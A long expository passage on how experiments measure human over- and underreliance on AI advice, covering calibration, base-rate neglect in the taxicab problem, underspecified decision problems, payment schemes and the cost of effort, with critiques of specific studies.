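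The objection holds when the model uses features that participants don't see, or when the score is accurate only on average. Researchers usually call a score calibrated if, among all predictions with a score of 80%, about 80% are right. Suppose 100 predictions have this score. The model predicts "no delay" 80 times and is right 72 times, and it predicts "delay" 20 times and is right 8 times. The score is calibrated because 80 of the 100 predictions are right, but only 40% of the "delay" predictions are right.

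The wording is a problem in any case, because participants don't know how the researchers calculated the score. One participant might read "80% confidence" as an 80% chance of delay and turn the flight down. Another might read it as how often the AI is right in general, assume that one flight in ten is late, calculate a 31% chance of delay and book. Both would have reasoned correctly from their reading of the label. A label such as "of flights like this one for which the AI predicted a delay, 80% were late" would rule out the second reading.

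After the repair, the score is the posterior and never falls below 50%. Because both errors cost 50 cents, a participant with no outside knowledge should then follow the AI on every flight, which makes overreliance impossible. Hullman and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. The hypothetical researchers found that explanations made people follow wrong advice more often, but following was the normative decision on those flights, so the group with explanations made better decisions on them. For overreliance to be possible, the study would need different payoffs. Under the unequal payoffs, participants should reject a "no delay" prediction whenever its confidence is below 64%.

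Participants also need to know how the researchers produce the outcome. Without that, the problem can be undefined even for someone with a correct posterior. In a second invented study by Hullman and colleagues, participants see election forecasts, decide whether to vote, and earn 25 cents whenever their assigned candidate wins a simulated election. The simulation ignores their votes, but the instructions don't make this clear, so some will reasonably assume that voting helps. If the researchers charged for voting and explained the simulation, the correct answer would be never to vote. Participants would then have all the information they need, but the problem would no longer have much to do with elections.

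### Stating the numbers: the taxicab problem

Where a posterior isn't available, a researcher can state the base rate and the AI's error rates and leave the arithmetic to participants. Psychologists have studied problems like this for half a century, and the most famous is a puzzle by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the version in Bar-Hillel's *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (1977), 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab causes a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness says it was Green. The court tested the witness in similar light, and the witness identified each colour correctly 80% of the time. Participants have to estimate the probability that the cab was Green.

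The textbook answer weighs Green cabs correctly identified against Blue cabs mistaken for Green:

$$\frac{0.15\times0.8}{0.15\times0.8+0.85\times0.2}=\frac{0.12}{0.29}\approx 41\%$$

Bar-Hillel gave the problem mostly to applicants to the Hebrew University, as part of their entrance exams. The median answer was 80%. About 36% gave exactly that figure, which is the witness's accuracy with no allowance for the base rate, and only about 10% came close to the correct answer of 41%. Rewording the problem and changing the order of the information made little difference. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect. Participants make the same error when they hear "the AI is 80% accurate" and assume that every warning is 80% likely to be true.

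The critics questioned whether 41% was the right answer. It assumes, among other things, that the cab in the accident is like a random draw from all the cabs in the city. If the Blue company mostly works days, and the two companies have equal numbers of cabs out at night, the base rate is 50% and the popular answer of 80% is correct. The problem does not give the companies' hours. *Implicit assumptions in the Tversky/Kahneman example of the blue and green taxicabs*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, replies to a reader that neither of two versions of the puzzle is fully specified, because both rely on unstated assumptions of independence or random sampling.

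In 1983 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum questioned a different assumption. The textbook solution assumes that the witness has the same error rates on the street as in the court's test, but people who have to identify something in poor conditions tend to demand more evidence before reporting the rarer possibility. A witness who knows that Green cabs are rare may say "Green" only when fairly sure. Take the standard model of perception, in which the two colours produce overlapping bell curves of evidence. Suppose the witness scored 80% on each colour in a test with equal numbers of both, and on the street uses the threshold for saying "Green" that minimises total errors. They would then recognise 42.5% of Green cabs and mistake 3.1% of Blue cabs for Green, and a cab they called Green would have about a 71% chance of being Green. The same facts can therefore support an answer of 41%, 71% or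 80%, depending on the assumptions added to them.

Koehler (1996), in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, extended the criticism to the whole literature. He argued that psychologists had "oversold" the fallacy, that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and that few tasks fit the simple Bayesian framework unambiguously. One of the published replies, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), found much of this persuasive but defended laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard as useful.

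A later experiment supports the reply. *Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024) kept the numbers of the taxicab problem but specified the details that problem leaves out. In each round a new state was drawn at random, with a 15% chance of the rarer one, and participants saw a signal that was right 80% of the time. The correct probability of the rarer state after a positive signal is then 41%, with no further assumptions needed. Participants' first answers averaged 64%, and more than half were consistent with ignoring the base rate completely. People do neglect base rates, but researchers needed a fully specified problem to establish that the mistake was the participants' own.

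So in reliance studies, telling participants the base rate and the AI's accuracy is enough to define the normative decision, but not enough to make them reach it. A researcher who has given participants these numbers can fairly describe a failure to reach that decision as an error in reasoning about probabilities, which is different from trusting an AI too much.

### Learning from examples and feedback

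Esponda and colleagues also tested whether experience corrects the error. In each of 200 rounds, participants gave their beliefs and then learned the true state. Some knew the base rate and the signal's accuracy from the start, and others had to learn everything from the outcomes.

| What participants received | Average belief after a positive signal, round 200 |
|---|---|
| Both numbers | 54% |
| Neither number | 46% |
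| Both numbers, and a message after round one if their answer was wrong | 43% |
| Both numbers, and a running summary of past outcomes | 44% |
| Neither number, and a running summary of past outcomes | 41% |
| Correct answer | 41% |

Participants who had the numbers ended further from the truth than those who did not. If both errors cost the same, people with beliefs of 54% and 46% would also act differently, and the better-informed person would be wrong. The researchers attribute the larger error to misplaced confidence, which made participants attend less to feedback and give it less weight. When participants could lock in their answers and stop looking at outcomes, only about half of those with the numbers chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those without.

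Giving participants the numbers still has a benefit. When the researchers changed the base rate and the accuracy at the end and told everyone the new values, participants who had worked with stated numbers throughout came closer to the correct answer than those who had learned only from outcomes. The second group had learned the right belief for the old problem but knew less about how to calculate a new one.

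Learning from feedback is also slow. The hotel and used-car experiments described earlier had 16 trials each, compared with 200 rounds here, and their participants saw far more information than a single yes/no signal. A rational person would learn from each outcome too, so the normative decision changes during the experiment. Hullman and colleagues point out that the researcher has to account for this and usually needs many trials before beliefs settle.

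Worked examples before the trials avoid the moving target, but a small set can mislead participants. Suppose the AI from the first table is used at a base rate of 10%, and each participant sees 20 past flights with the AI's predictions and the true outcomes. On average, about five of the predictions will be "delay". In the long run only 31% of "delay" predictions are right, but in a set with exactly five, there is about a 17% chance that most are right. Roughly one in six participants who see such a set would therefore have good reason to believe the AI's warnings. A researcher who judges those participants by the long-run figure will conclude that they overrely on the AI, even though they drew a sensible conclusion from an unrepresentative sample.

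Examples may also mislead participants about how well each of the AI's predictions performs. In studies of how people learn which cues predict an outcome, a frequent cue seems more strongly linked to the outcome than a rare cue that predicts it equally well. Shavit illustrates this with one cue that comes with the outcome 18 times in 24 and another that does so 6 times in 8. Both are right 75% of the time, but people see three times as many hits for the first. If the same holds for AI advice, participants will overrate whichever prediction the AI makes most often. A summary of the percentages, like the one that helped in the experiment by Esponda and colleagues, should reduce the problem.

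### When the stated accuracy does not match the trials

Participants can also receive a clear figure that is wrong for the trials they see. In the studies that Hullman and colleagues reviewed, this usually happened because researchers reported the AI's accuracy on its test data and then showed participants cases on which it did better or worse. Researchers often select cases deliberately, to include enough AI errors to measure how people respond to them.

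Participants who get no feedback will rationally rely on the stated accuracy, so the researcher must judge them by that figure even though it is wrong. If participants get feedback, they will notice that the AI's performance contradicts the figure. An AI with 80% accuracy makes five or more mistakes in ten trials only about 3% of the time, so a participant who sees that many has good reason to doubt the instructions, and the researcher no longer knows what that participant believes.

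The mismatch also affects how the results can be interpreted. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. They had been told that the AI's historical accuracy was about 76%. Their 26-point shortfall from that figure can be attributed to relying too little on the AI only if the AI was also right on about 76% of the questions they saw. If it was right on only half, adopting every answer would have barely raised their accuracy above 49.8%.

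Other researchers deliberately withhold the AI's accuracy. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) compared two displays, one in augmented reality, using a simulated AI that suggested the best target in five trials out of eight, a poorer one in two and the worst in one. The study gave participants no information about accuracy and no feedback, so that differences in reliance would come from the displays and not from trust in the AI. Random variation in trust should average out between displays. But there is no single correct level of reliance here, because a participant who guesses that the AI is nearly always right should follow it far more than one who guesses that it is right half the time. The design can therefore show that one display leads people to follow the AI more, but not that they follow it too much.

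### What participants bring with them

One defence of leaving out such information is that participants already know something about the task. Most people have some idea of which flights run late, so they could perhaps judge from a flight's details how likely the AI's prediction is to be right.

Hullman and colleagues reply that the researcher is then grading people partly on whether their prior beliefs match the data. Suppose the trials come from an airline with unusually frequent delays in summer. A participant who thinks delays are worse in winter, which may well be true at their own airport, will score badly however well they use the display. Hullman and colleagues compare this to crowdsourcing platforms, where a task may have several plausible readings but the quality-control software pays only the workers who happened to choose a particular one.

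They solve this by collecting a first answer before showing the advice and treating it as part of the signal, so the decision becomes a choice between that answer and the AI's. The researcher needs to know only how often participants who expect a delay are right, not why they expect one.

In an example with 1,000 flights, 100 are late. The AI has 80% sensitivity and specificity, a participant's first answers have 70% of each, and the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's.

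| First answer | AI's prediction | Flights | Late | Chance of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Delay | 110 | 56 | 51% |
| Delay | No delay | 230 | 14 | 6% |
| No delay | Delay | 150 | 24 | 16% |
| No delay | No delay | 510 | 6 | 1% |

With equal costs, the participant should decline a flight only when both they and the AI predict a delay, and even then declining is barely better than booking. When the two disagree, the participant should always book. This means following the AI when it predicts "no delay" and overriding it when it predicts "delay", even though the AI is the more accurate of the two. If half of all flights were late, the participant should follow the AI in every disagreement, because it would be right in 63% of them.

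Participants who give a first answer still need to be informed, because they can only choose well in a disagreement if they have some idea of how accurate both they and the AI are. A yes/no first answer also doesn't distinguish a hunch from near-certainty. The first answer must be independent of the AI too, which is harder to achieve than it sounds.

The diagnosis experiment by von Felten and colleagues has several of these difficulties. They studied how people's neglect of base rates interacts with an AI trained on unbalanced data. They used symptom lists from medical websites to generate 300,000 artificial patients, a third each with a cold, influenza and dengue fever, and described them by ten symptoms that don't clearly identify any of the three. They trained one model on equal numbers of each disease and another on data in which about 90% of patients had dengue. The models were 81.9%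 and 73.2% accurate on new cases, but each was right on exactly half of the patients chosen for the experiment. Participants used both models, in random order.

When their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, participants followed the advice 55% of the time on average with the balanced model, but only 12% with the dengue-heavy model. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they resisted the advice 58% of the time with the balanced model and 75% with the dengue-heavy one. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that the unbalanced data disrupted people's ability to rely on the AI appropriately, and that some participants underrelied on it because they had noticed its systematic errors.

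The instructions suggest another reading, in which participants had good reason to reject the AI's advice. They described the cold as the most prevalent human disease, which people typically catch more than once a year, and dengue as very rare, with six locally acquired cases in Europe. A person who believes this and sees an AI repeatedly diagnose dengue from symptoms that fit a cold just as well should reject most of those diagnoses. Some of the patients did have dengue, and rejecting the diagnosis in those cases counts as a failure to use good advice, even though it was the better decision given the information provided.

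The measure of base-rate neglect has a similar problem. The researchers reasoned that people who neglect base rates would diagnose the three diseases about equally often before seeing any advice. The odds of answering "dengue" were 0.63 times those of answering "cold", but participants answered "influenza" and "cold" about equally often, which the researchers interpret as neglect of the difference in base rates between those two. But the three diseases were equally common in the balanced set, so participants who diagnosed each a third of the time would have matched the frequencies among the patients they saw and still been classed as neglecting base rates. Those who believed the instructions would have answered "cold" almost every time and been wrong about most patients.

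The advice changed people's answers. Advice from the balanced model lowered the odds of a dengue diagnosis, relative to a cold, by 21%, and advice from the dengue-heavy model raised them by 58%. People's first answers also shifted over the trials, toward dengue with the dengue-heavy model and away from it with the balanced one. Von Felten and colleagues see this as the AI's bias amplifying a human one. It could equally be reasonable learning, since someone who sees a screening tool repeatedly diagnose dengue might conclude that these patients are not typical Europeans. The researchers would have had to tell participants the actual mix of patients to distinguish between these explanations.

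The drift also means that the first answers were not independent of the AI, because from the second patient on, participants had already seen its advice on earlier patients. Researchers who need to measure what people know without the AI can collect the first answers to all the cases before showing any advice.

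## What published experiments leave unstated

Von Felten and colleagues did not tell participants the true mix of patients, and Schemmer and colleagues did not tell them how often the AI was right. Omissions like these are common. Two reviews have counted them, one covering the whole decision problem and the other payment.

### A count of 46 experiments

In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline checked how many published studies meet their standard. They took a random sample of 46 from a survey of human–AI decision-making experiments by Vivian Lai and colleagues. They describe the sample as computer science papers from 2018 to 2021, although their list also includes three older ones. They asked five questions about each study:

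- Does the task have a true answer against which responses could be scored?
- Do the researchers draw conclusions about flaws in people's decisions?
- Did participants receive enough information for a perfectly rational person to find the best response?
- Did the researchers analyse responses by the same scoring rule that they used for payment?
- Did the researchers pay the same amount for every response, right or wrong?

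They judged that the framework applied to 39 studies. They described the other seven as studies of perceptions, such as whether an algorithm seems fair, or of personal reactions, such as opinions of a recommended film. In all 39, the researchers drew conclusions about flawed decisions, for instance that people relied on the AI too much or too little. The table combines the answers to the third and fourth questions, using the study-by-study results in the paper's appendix.

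| Information given to participants | Same rule for pay and analysis | Different rules | Mixed or unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough in every condition | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Enough in some conditions | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Not enough | 3 | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| Unclear from the paper | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 25 | 7 | 39 |

Only four of the 39 studies gave participants enough information in every condition and judged them by the same rule that determined their pay. Fourteen studies paid a flat rate, one did so in some of its experiments, and 16 did not. Seven gave too little detail to tell, and the coders marked the question as not applicable to one.

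The count is lenient in that the coders accepted a flat payment as a clear scoring rule, since it is obvious what each answer earns. A study could therefore pass the third question even if every answer paid the same. One of the seven passing studies, by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, paid a flat rate. The appendix also lists it as using the same rule for payment and analysis, which is hard to reconcile with flat payment. Without this study, six studies gave enough information and three met both conditions.

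Under the second question, though, any ranking of conditions counts as a conclusion about flawed decisions, even if a study reported only that one display led to more accurate answers than another. A randomised experiment can support that claim without a full decision problem, so not all of the underspecified studies reached unfounded conclusions.

The answers also depend on judgement. Two coders divided the studies between them and discussed the difficult ones, so many of the codes come from one person's reading. Both had helped to write the standard they applied. They could judge only what the papers and supplements reported, so researchers who told participants the base rate but left this out of the paper would appear to have withheld it. But even if all four unclear studies were sound, 28 of the 39 gave participants too little information in at least one condition.

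### How researchers pay participants

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed payment in 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. It also started from the list by Lai and colleagues and added papers up to November 2023, so the two reviews overlap and are not independent evidence.

Of the 97 papers, 52 mention a bonus and eight don't mention incentives. Most of the papers give no reason for the amounts, though a few cite the minimum wage, the platform's recommendation or a pilot study. Only 12 discuss how the payment might have affected the results, and five discuss how the researchers explained the payment to participants. Kaur and colleagues point out that researchers who don't describe their incentives may still have thought about them.

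The bonuses that the papers do describe reward quite different behaviour. The table below lists the formulas quoted by Kaur and colleagues, and its right-hand column shows what each one rewards in a participant who wants to earn as much as possible.

| Bonus | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| 5 cents for each correct label | Choosing the more likely answer every time |
| 5 cents for a correct prediction, minus 2 cents for a wrong one | The same, since a right answer is always worth 7 cents more than a wrong one |
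| $1 if one randomly chosen prediction is correct | The same, with less at stake on each trial |
| $5 if overall accuracy is above 65% | Finishing above 65%, by any margin |
| 50 cents for a forecast within five percentiles of the truth, and 10 cents less for each further five | Being close, although every miss of more than 25 percentiles earns nothing |
| A large bonus for the two people who make the most play money | Beating other participants, which can favour long shots |

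The first three formulas weight both kinds of error equally, so they put the threshold at 50%. The 2-cent penalty applies equally to false alarms and misses, so it would matter only if participants could decline to answer.

The 65% rule can make it better to ignore good advice. Suppose a participant knows that the AI is right on exactly 12 of 20 trials, but not which 12. Following the AI every time gives an accuracy of 60% and no bonus. Tossing a coin on every trial gives an average accuracy of only 50%, but about a 6% chance of getting the 14 correct answers needed for the $5. A researcher who compared average accuracy would conclude that the coin-tosser had failed to use the AI, although tossing the coin was the better way to earn money.

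That formula comes from Julia Dressel and Hany Farid's 2018 study of how well people predict reoffending. Hullman and colleagues placed this study and six others outside their framework, even though researchers can only pay for accuracy if there is a true answer. They applied the framework to another study of human predictions of reoffending, by Lin and colleagues, so at least one of these two classifications looks like a mistake.

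Some researchers announce one payment rule and use another. According to Kaur and colleagues, Devleena Das and Sonia Chernova told participants that at least the top half would earn a $2 bonus for thoroughness, then paid it to everyone. Von Felten and colleagues did something similar with their accuracy bonus. Participants respond to the rule they are told, so researchers should treat that rule as part of the decision problem. Participants also have to understand the rule. Ben Green and Yiling Chen explained theirs in a tutorial and tested participants on it before the task began.

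### Four recurring faults

When researchers pay a flat rate, they often ask participants to be as accurate as possible. Hullman and colleagues disregard such requests when coding studies, because a person who cared only about money would ignore them. This is strict, since many participants will try to do what the researcher asks. If they all aim for accuracy, grading them by accuracy does little harm. The request is less reliable in tasks such as diagnosis or bail, where participants may consider some errors worse than others.

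Leaving out the prior or the AI's accuracy is harder to excuse, because participants can't work these out themselves. The omission does the most damage when some conditions supply the information and others don't, as in three of the studies that Hullman and colleagues reviewed. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and participants are right 60% of the time on their own. Participants who know both figures should follow the AI and will be right on 80% of trials. Those who know nothing about the AI might reasonably keep their own answers and be right on 60%. Neither group has made a reasoning error, so the 20-point gap measures the value of the information.

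A few practice trials are a poor substitute for telling participants how accurate an adviser is. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, participants learned the correct answers to three practice tasks and then completed 50 trials. An adviser who is right 60% of the time has a 22% chance of getting three tasks right in a row, and an adviser who is right 80% of the time has a 51% chance. Even if an adviser got all three practice tasks right, participants would therefore learn little about whether it was right 60% or 80% of the time.

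The mismatch between payment and analysis affects at least 25 of the 39 studies. The coin-tosser is an extreme example, but any difference between the two rules means that participants may be pursuing a goal other than the one the researcher measures. (A later section explains how to choose one rule for both.)

Researchers also tend to treat 100% accuracy as attainable. Hullman and colleagues found this even in studies that gave participants all the information they needed. If an AI is right on 80% of flights and participants can add nothing of their own, they can score at most 80%. A group that scores 74% is 6 points below the best possible result, but measuring against 100% would put the gap at 26 points.

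The mistake can also affect a comparison of displays. Suppose a new display adds information that would let a perfect reasoner be right 90% of the time, and participants' accuracy rises from 74% to 78%. The new display has improved their decisions, but they now fall 12 points short of what the information allows. A researcher who looks only at accuracy would miss how much of the new information participants failed to use.

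### Five recent experiments

Neither review covers papers published after 2023. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 more recent studies, most from 2023 to 2025, in which researchers still defined appropriate reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. Experiments from 2026 have some of the same gaps, but several specify their payoffs well.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. A correct final answer earned 10 points, and a wrong one carried no penalty. The top three teams in each of two tournaments won $150, $100 and $50. Under these payoffs, a team should submit whichever answer it thinks is most likely to be right.

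It is less clear what the players knew about the AI systems, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. Gor and colleagues write that players knew nothing about the systems at first and learned by watching them play, but in their ethics statement they report telling participants the systems' model types and skill levels. Readers can't tell which account is right, and the difference matters a good deal in the early rounds.

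Teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AI's answers and 81.7% afterwards. Gor and colleagues define overreliance as abandoning a right answer for a wrong one from the AI, which happened 1.7% of the time. They define underreliance as keeping a wrong answer when an AI had the right one, which happened 3.9% of the time. They state that the optimal rate of both is 0%, and add in a footnote that this is unrealistic because some questions are flawed or out of date.

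Even if the questions were flawless, 0% would not be a sensible target. A team that switches to the AI's answer whenever the AI is more likely to be right will sometimes abandon a right answer. Both rates can be zero only if the team always knows who is right.

The same standard leads Gor and colleagues to a doubtful conclusion about bias. When a team's wrong answer matched one AI's answer and the other AI was right, the team kept its answer in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%). The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias. But the team didn't know its answer was wrong, only that one AI agreed with it and the other didn't. According to the counts in the paper's appendix, teams in this position were right at least 183 times, and the other AI was right 31 times. Keeping the answer was therefore the better choice by about six to one.

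Teams also seem to have taken their own certainty into account, as sensible players would. When they were confident and the AI disagreed, they were right at least 178 times and the AI was right 21 times. They kept their wrong answer in 17 of those 21 cases. When they were unsure and the AI disagreed, the AI was right more often than they were, and they kept their wrong answer in only 3 of 10 cases. These numbers are small.

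*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) also specified payoffs in some conditions. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six hard questions about visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. By design, the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In the conditions with money at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong answer lost 10 cents and declining earned nothing, so participants should answer only if they think they are more than 50% likely to be right. In the other conditions, a wrong answer cost no more than declining, so participants had no financial reason to decline.

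Access to AI advice reduced how often people declined to answer, from 36% to 6% in the first experiment, which had no stakes, and from 41% to 8% in the fourth experiment's condition with stakes. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what participants had reason to believe about the tool. The researchers also tried the questions on three leading AI models, which all failed the hardest one but were often right on the others. Someone who expected advice of that quality could reasonably think it more than 50% likely to be right, and answer.

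The explicit payoffs also show that participants without AI declined too few questions. In the third and fourth experiments, participants with money at stake and no AI advice were right on fewer than half of the questions they answered. As a group, they would have earned more by declining every question, but they declined only 21% of the time in one experiment and 41% in the other. The researchers used the group without AI as the baseline for how often people decline, so the baseline itself was too low under the stated payoffs.

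In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues showed some participants two assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications, along with the AI's overall verdict. When the two assessments agreed, seeing them made participants more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Agreement therefore didn't indicate whether the verdict was right, and the researchers conclude that it acted as a persuasive cue.

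Outside the experiment, agreement is usually informative. If two independent assessments of a question with two possible answers are each right 75% of the time, they are right in 90% of the cases where they agree. Participants can't tell from a listing that this set of cars is an exception. Following the AI more when the assessments agree is therefore a mistake only for participants who had learned, from instructions or feedback, that agreement was uninformative for these cars.

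*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that participants overrelied on the AI on 122 difficult items about which it had low confidence. Participants saw the AI's two most likely answers. They adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. The 61.0% is the evidence for overreliance. But someone who always followed the AI would have got 46 items right. When participants rejected a wrong suggestion, they answered correctly only 28.9% of the time, so someone who rejected every suggestion would have got about 22 items right (28.9% of the 76 on which the AI was wrong). Participants who couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones would therefore have done better to follow them all.

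In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs when they receive AI recommendations, participants earned $6 for completing 160 rounds and could earn another $6 depending on one randomly chosen decision. Their answers therefore affected their pay, but each round accounted for less than 4 cents of the expected bonus. The next section describes experiments that vary the payment, which can test whether sums of that size change how people use advice.

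### What an underspecified experiment can still show

A study that leaves out part of the decision problem can still be a good experiment. If researchers assign participants to conditions at random, a reliable difference between the groups is an effect of the conditions. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a study that states no prior or scoring rule, in which people with AI advice are more accurate on average than people without it. The researchers can conclude that the advice caused the improvement, but not that people without advice reason badly, because they never gave those people the information needed to do well.

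The same distinction applies to the recent experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues showed in all five of their experiments that access to AI makes people less willing to decline to answer a question. Mishra and colleagues showed that displaying agreement between assessments makes people follow the AI more. Neither result depends on what participants believed about the AI, but whether their behaviour was a mistake does depend on those beliefs.

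A causal difference doesn't always settle which condition is better. Suppose that users of one interface make 10 misses and 20 false alarms in 100 cases, and users of another make 20 misses and 8 false alarms. Accuracy is higher with the second interface, at 72% compared with 70%. But if each miss is a loss of three units and each false alarm a loss of one, the total loss is 50 units with the first interface and 68 with the second. Researchers who don't know the losses can still report misses and false alarms separately, so that readers can apply their own values. An interface that reduces both kinds of error is better whatever the losses are.

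The size of the effect may also be specific to the experiment. When participants must guess the payoffs or the AI's accuracy, the average difference between conditions combines the responses of people who made different guesses. With clearer instructions, the same display might have a larger effect, a smaller one or none.

Some individual choices are mistakes under any payoffs and any reasonable beliefs, such as paying for protection against drawing a black ball when the ball is certain to be white. Researchers can build such cases into a reliance study by including advice that contradicts what is plainly visible on the screen. If an AI gives an invoice total of £1,200 but the three amounts listed add up to £200, a participant who accepts the AI's total is overrelying on it, even if the researcher never stated a base rate or a bonus.

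## How payment schemes change reliance

When a study doesn't state its payoffs, readers can't tell whether participants relied on the AI correctly. The omission matters more because participants change how they use advice when researchers vary the payment, sometimes for a few pence per answer.

### Fixed, performance and tournament pay

In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) had 1,489 people estimate the nightly prices of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna from a photograph, a description, review scores and a map. Some participants earned a fixed sum, some earned more for accurate estimates, and some competed in a tournament. Within each payment group, some people received no advice, some saw an estimate from an algorithm trained on real Vienna listings, and some saw an estimate described as combining the algorithm with the advice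 of five local pricing experts. Those who received advice gave one estimate before seeing it and a final estimate afterward.

When answers are numbers, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers therefore measure reliance by the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that a person covers:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

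A participant who starts at $60, sees advice of $100 and settles on $70 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. The weight is 0 if the participant ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

Compared with fixed pay, performance pay raised the average weight of advice by about 0.10 and tournament pay by about 0.07. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much weight it was best to give the advice. Greiner and colleagues calculated which combination of first estimate and advice best fitted the true prices. For participants with plain AI advice, it was 0.05 times the first estimate plus 0.85 times the advice, which puts about 94% of the total weight on the advice. For people who worked without advice, the best combination would have put 97% on the algorithm's estimates. So participants gained, on average, by moving closer to the algorithm.

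Those who moved less had not necessarily reasoned badly, because the description of the human–AI version listed the model's training data and features but not its accuracy.

The extra reliance did not significantly reduce the error of the final estimates. In the last five tasks, AI advice reduced the average error by about 24 points, while neither kind of incentive changed it by much more than 1 point. Greiner and colleagues suspected that differences between people had hidden a small gain. When they recalculated the final estimates as if everyone in a group had given the advice the group's average weight, performance pay reduced the error by about 1.5 points, but tournament pay still made no significant difference. Their early abstract, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, reported that incentives improved performance as well as reliance. The abstract of the 2024 working paper reports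 only more time spent and more reliance.

Among people who received advice, those with performance or tournament pay spent about six seconds longer on the first estimate but hardly any longer on the final one. Their first estimates were no more accurate.

The payment scheme may also have changed how much the description of the algorithm affected reliance. Under fixed pay, mentioning the five experts raised the weight of advice by about 0.07. Under tournament pay, it made no difference. The difference between the schemes is not quite statistically significant, but it illustrates a risk for any study that compares displays. Researchers who ran only the fixed-pay version would conclude that people rely more on an algorithm with human input, but this might not hold for people with money at stake.

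### The effort of working out an answer

The scoring rules considered so far depend only on the answer and the state, but participants also care about how much work an answer takes. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) add this effort to the decision problem in *When Thinking Pays Off*. They consider a person who sees the AI's answer and can either accept it or work out an answer independently, which they call solving. Let $\gamma$ be the reward for a correct answer, $\beta$ the size of the penalty for a wrong one, and $\lambda$ the effort cost of solving, in the same units.

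| | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | $\gamma$ | $-\beta$ |
| Solve | $\gamma-\lambda$ | $-\beta-\lambda$ |

Let $P_{AI}$ be the probability that the AI is right in this case, and $P_H$ the probability that the person would be right after solving it. Accepting earns $P_{AI}\gamma-(1-P_{AI})\beta$ on average, which equals $P_{AI}(\gamma+\beta)-\beta$. Solving earns $P_H(\gamma+\beta)-\beta-\lambda$. The person should therefore accept the AI's answer when:

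$$P_{AI}\;\ge\;P_H-\frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

Under this rule, a person who can judge the case without effort should accept the AI's advice whenever the AI is at least as likely to be right as they are. If judging takes effort, they should also accept advice that is somewhat less reliable than their own judgement. The last term shows how much less reliable it can be.

Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence and a wrong one earns nothing. The person would be right 70% of the time, and the AI is right 60% of the time. Solving the task instead of accepting the AI's answer raises the chance of earning the 6 pence by 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.6 pence. If solving takes 20 seconds, the extra 0.6 pence amounts to about £1.08 an hour, which many people would reasonably decline. Someone who would need at least 1 penny to make the effort should accept any AI that is up to about 17 percentage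 points less accurate than they are, because 1 penny is about 17% of the 6 pence payment.

Accepting the AI's advice was this person's best decision, given the payment for a correct answer and the effort of answering unaided. A researcher who scores answers by accuracy will still call it overreliance, because the advice was less accurate than the person's own judgement. The person may have known exactly how accurate both were, and explaining the AI's errors would not change their choice. Paying 60 pence for a correct answer probably would, because saving a penny's worth of effort would then justify giving up less than 2 percentage points of accuracy.

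Flat payment, which is common in reliance experiments, is the extreme case. Both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are zero in monetary terms, so a participant who cared only about money and effort should accept everything the AI suggests. For participants who also want to do well, reliance depends partly on how much they care and how tired they are.

Whether effort belongs in the standard depends on the purpose of the study. A hospital studying how accurate its doctors' decisions are may leave effort out. If it wants to know whether doctors use their time well, it has to include the time that a careful second look takes from other patients. Holstein and colleagues accept that workers in low-stakes jobs may reasonably give up a little accuracy to save effort, but think that accuracy and fairness must come first in healthcare and criminal justice.

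### Paying people to solve the problem themselves

Holstein and colleagues propose to offset the cost of effort with a bonus, $\theta$, for each correct answer that a person reaches by solving. The condition for accepting the AI's answer becomes:

$$P_{AI}\;\ge\;P_H+\frac{\theta P_H-\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

A bonus of $\lambda/P_H$ exactly cancels the cost of effort. For example, if the effort of solving a case is worth a penny ($\lambda = 1$) and the person is right half the time ($P_H = 0.5$), the bonus is 2 pence. A larger bonus makes it worthwhile to solve cases that the AI would have answered better.

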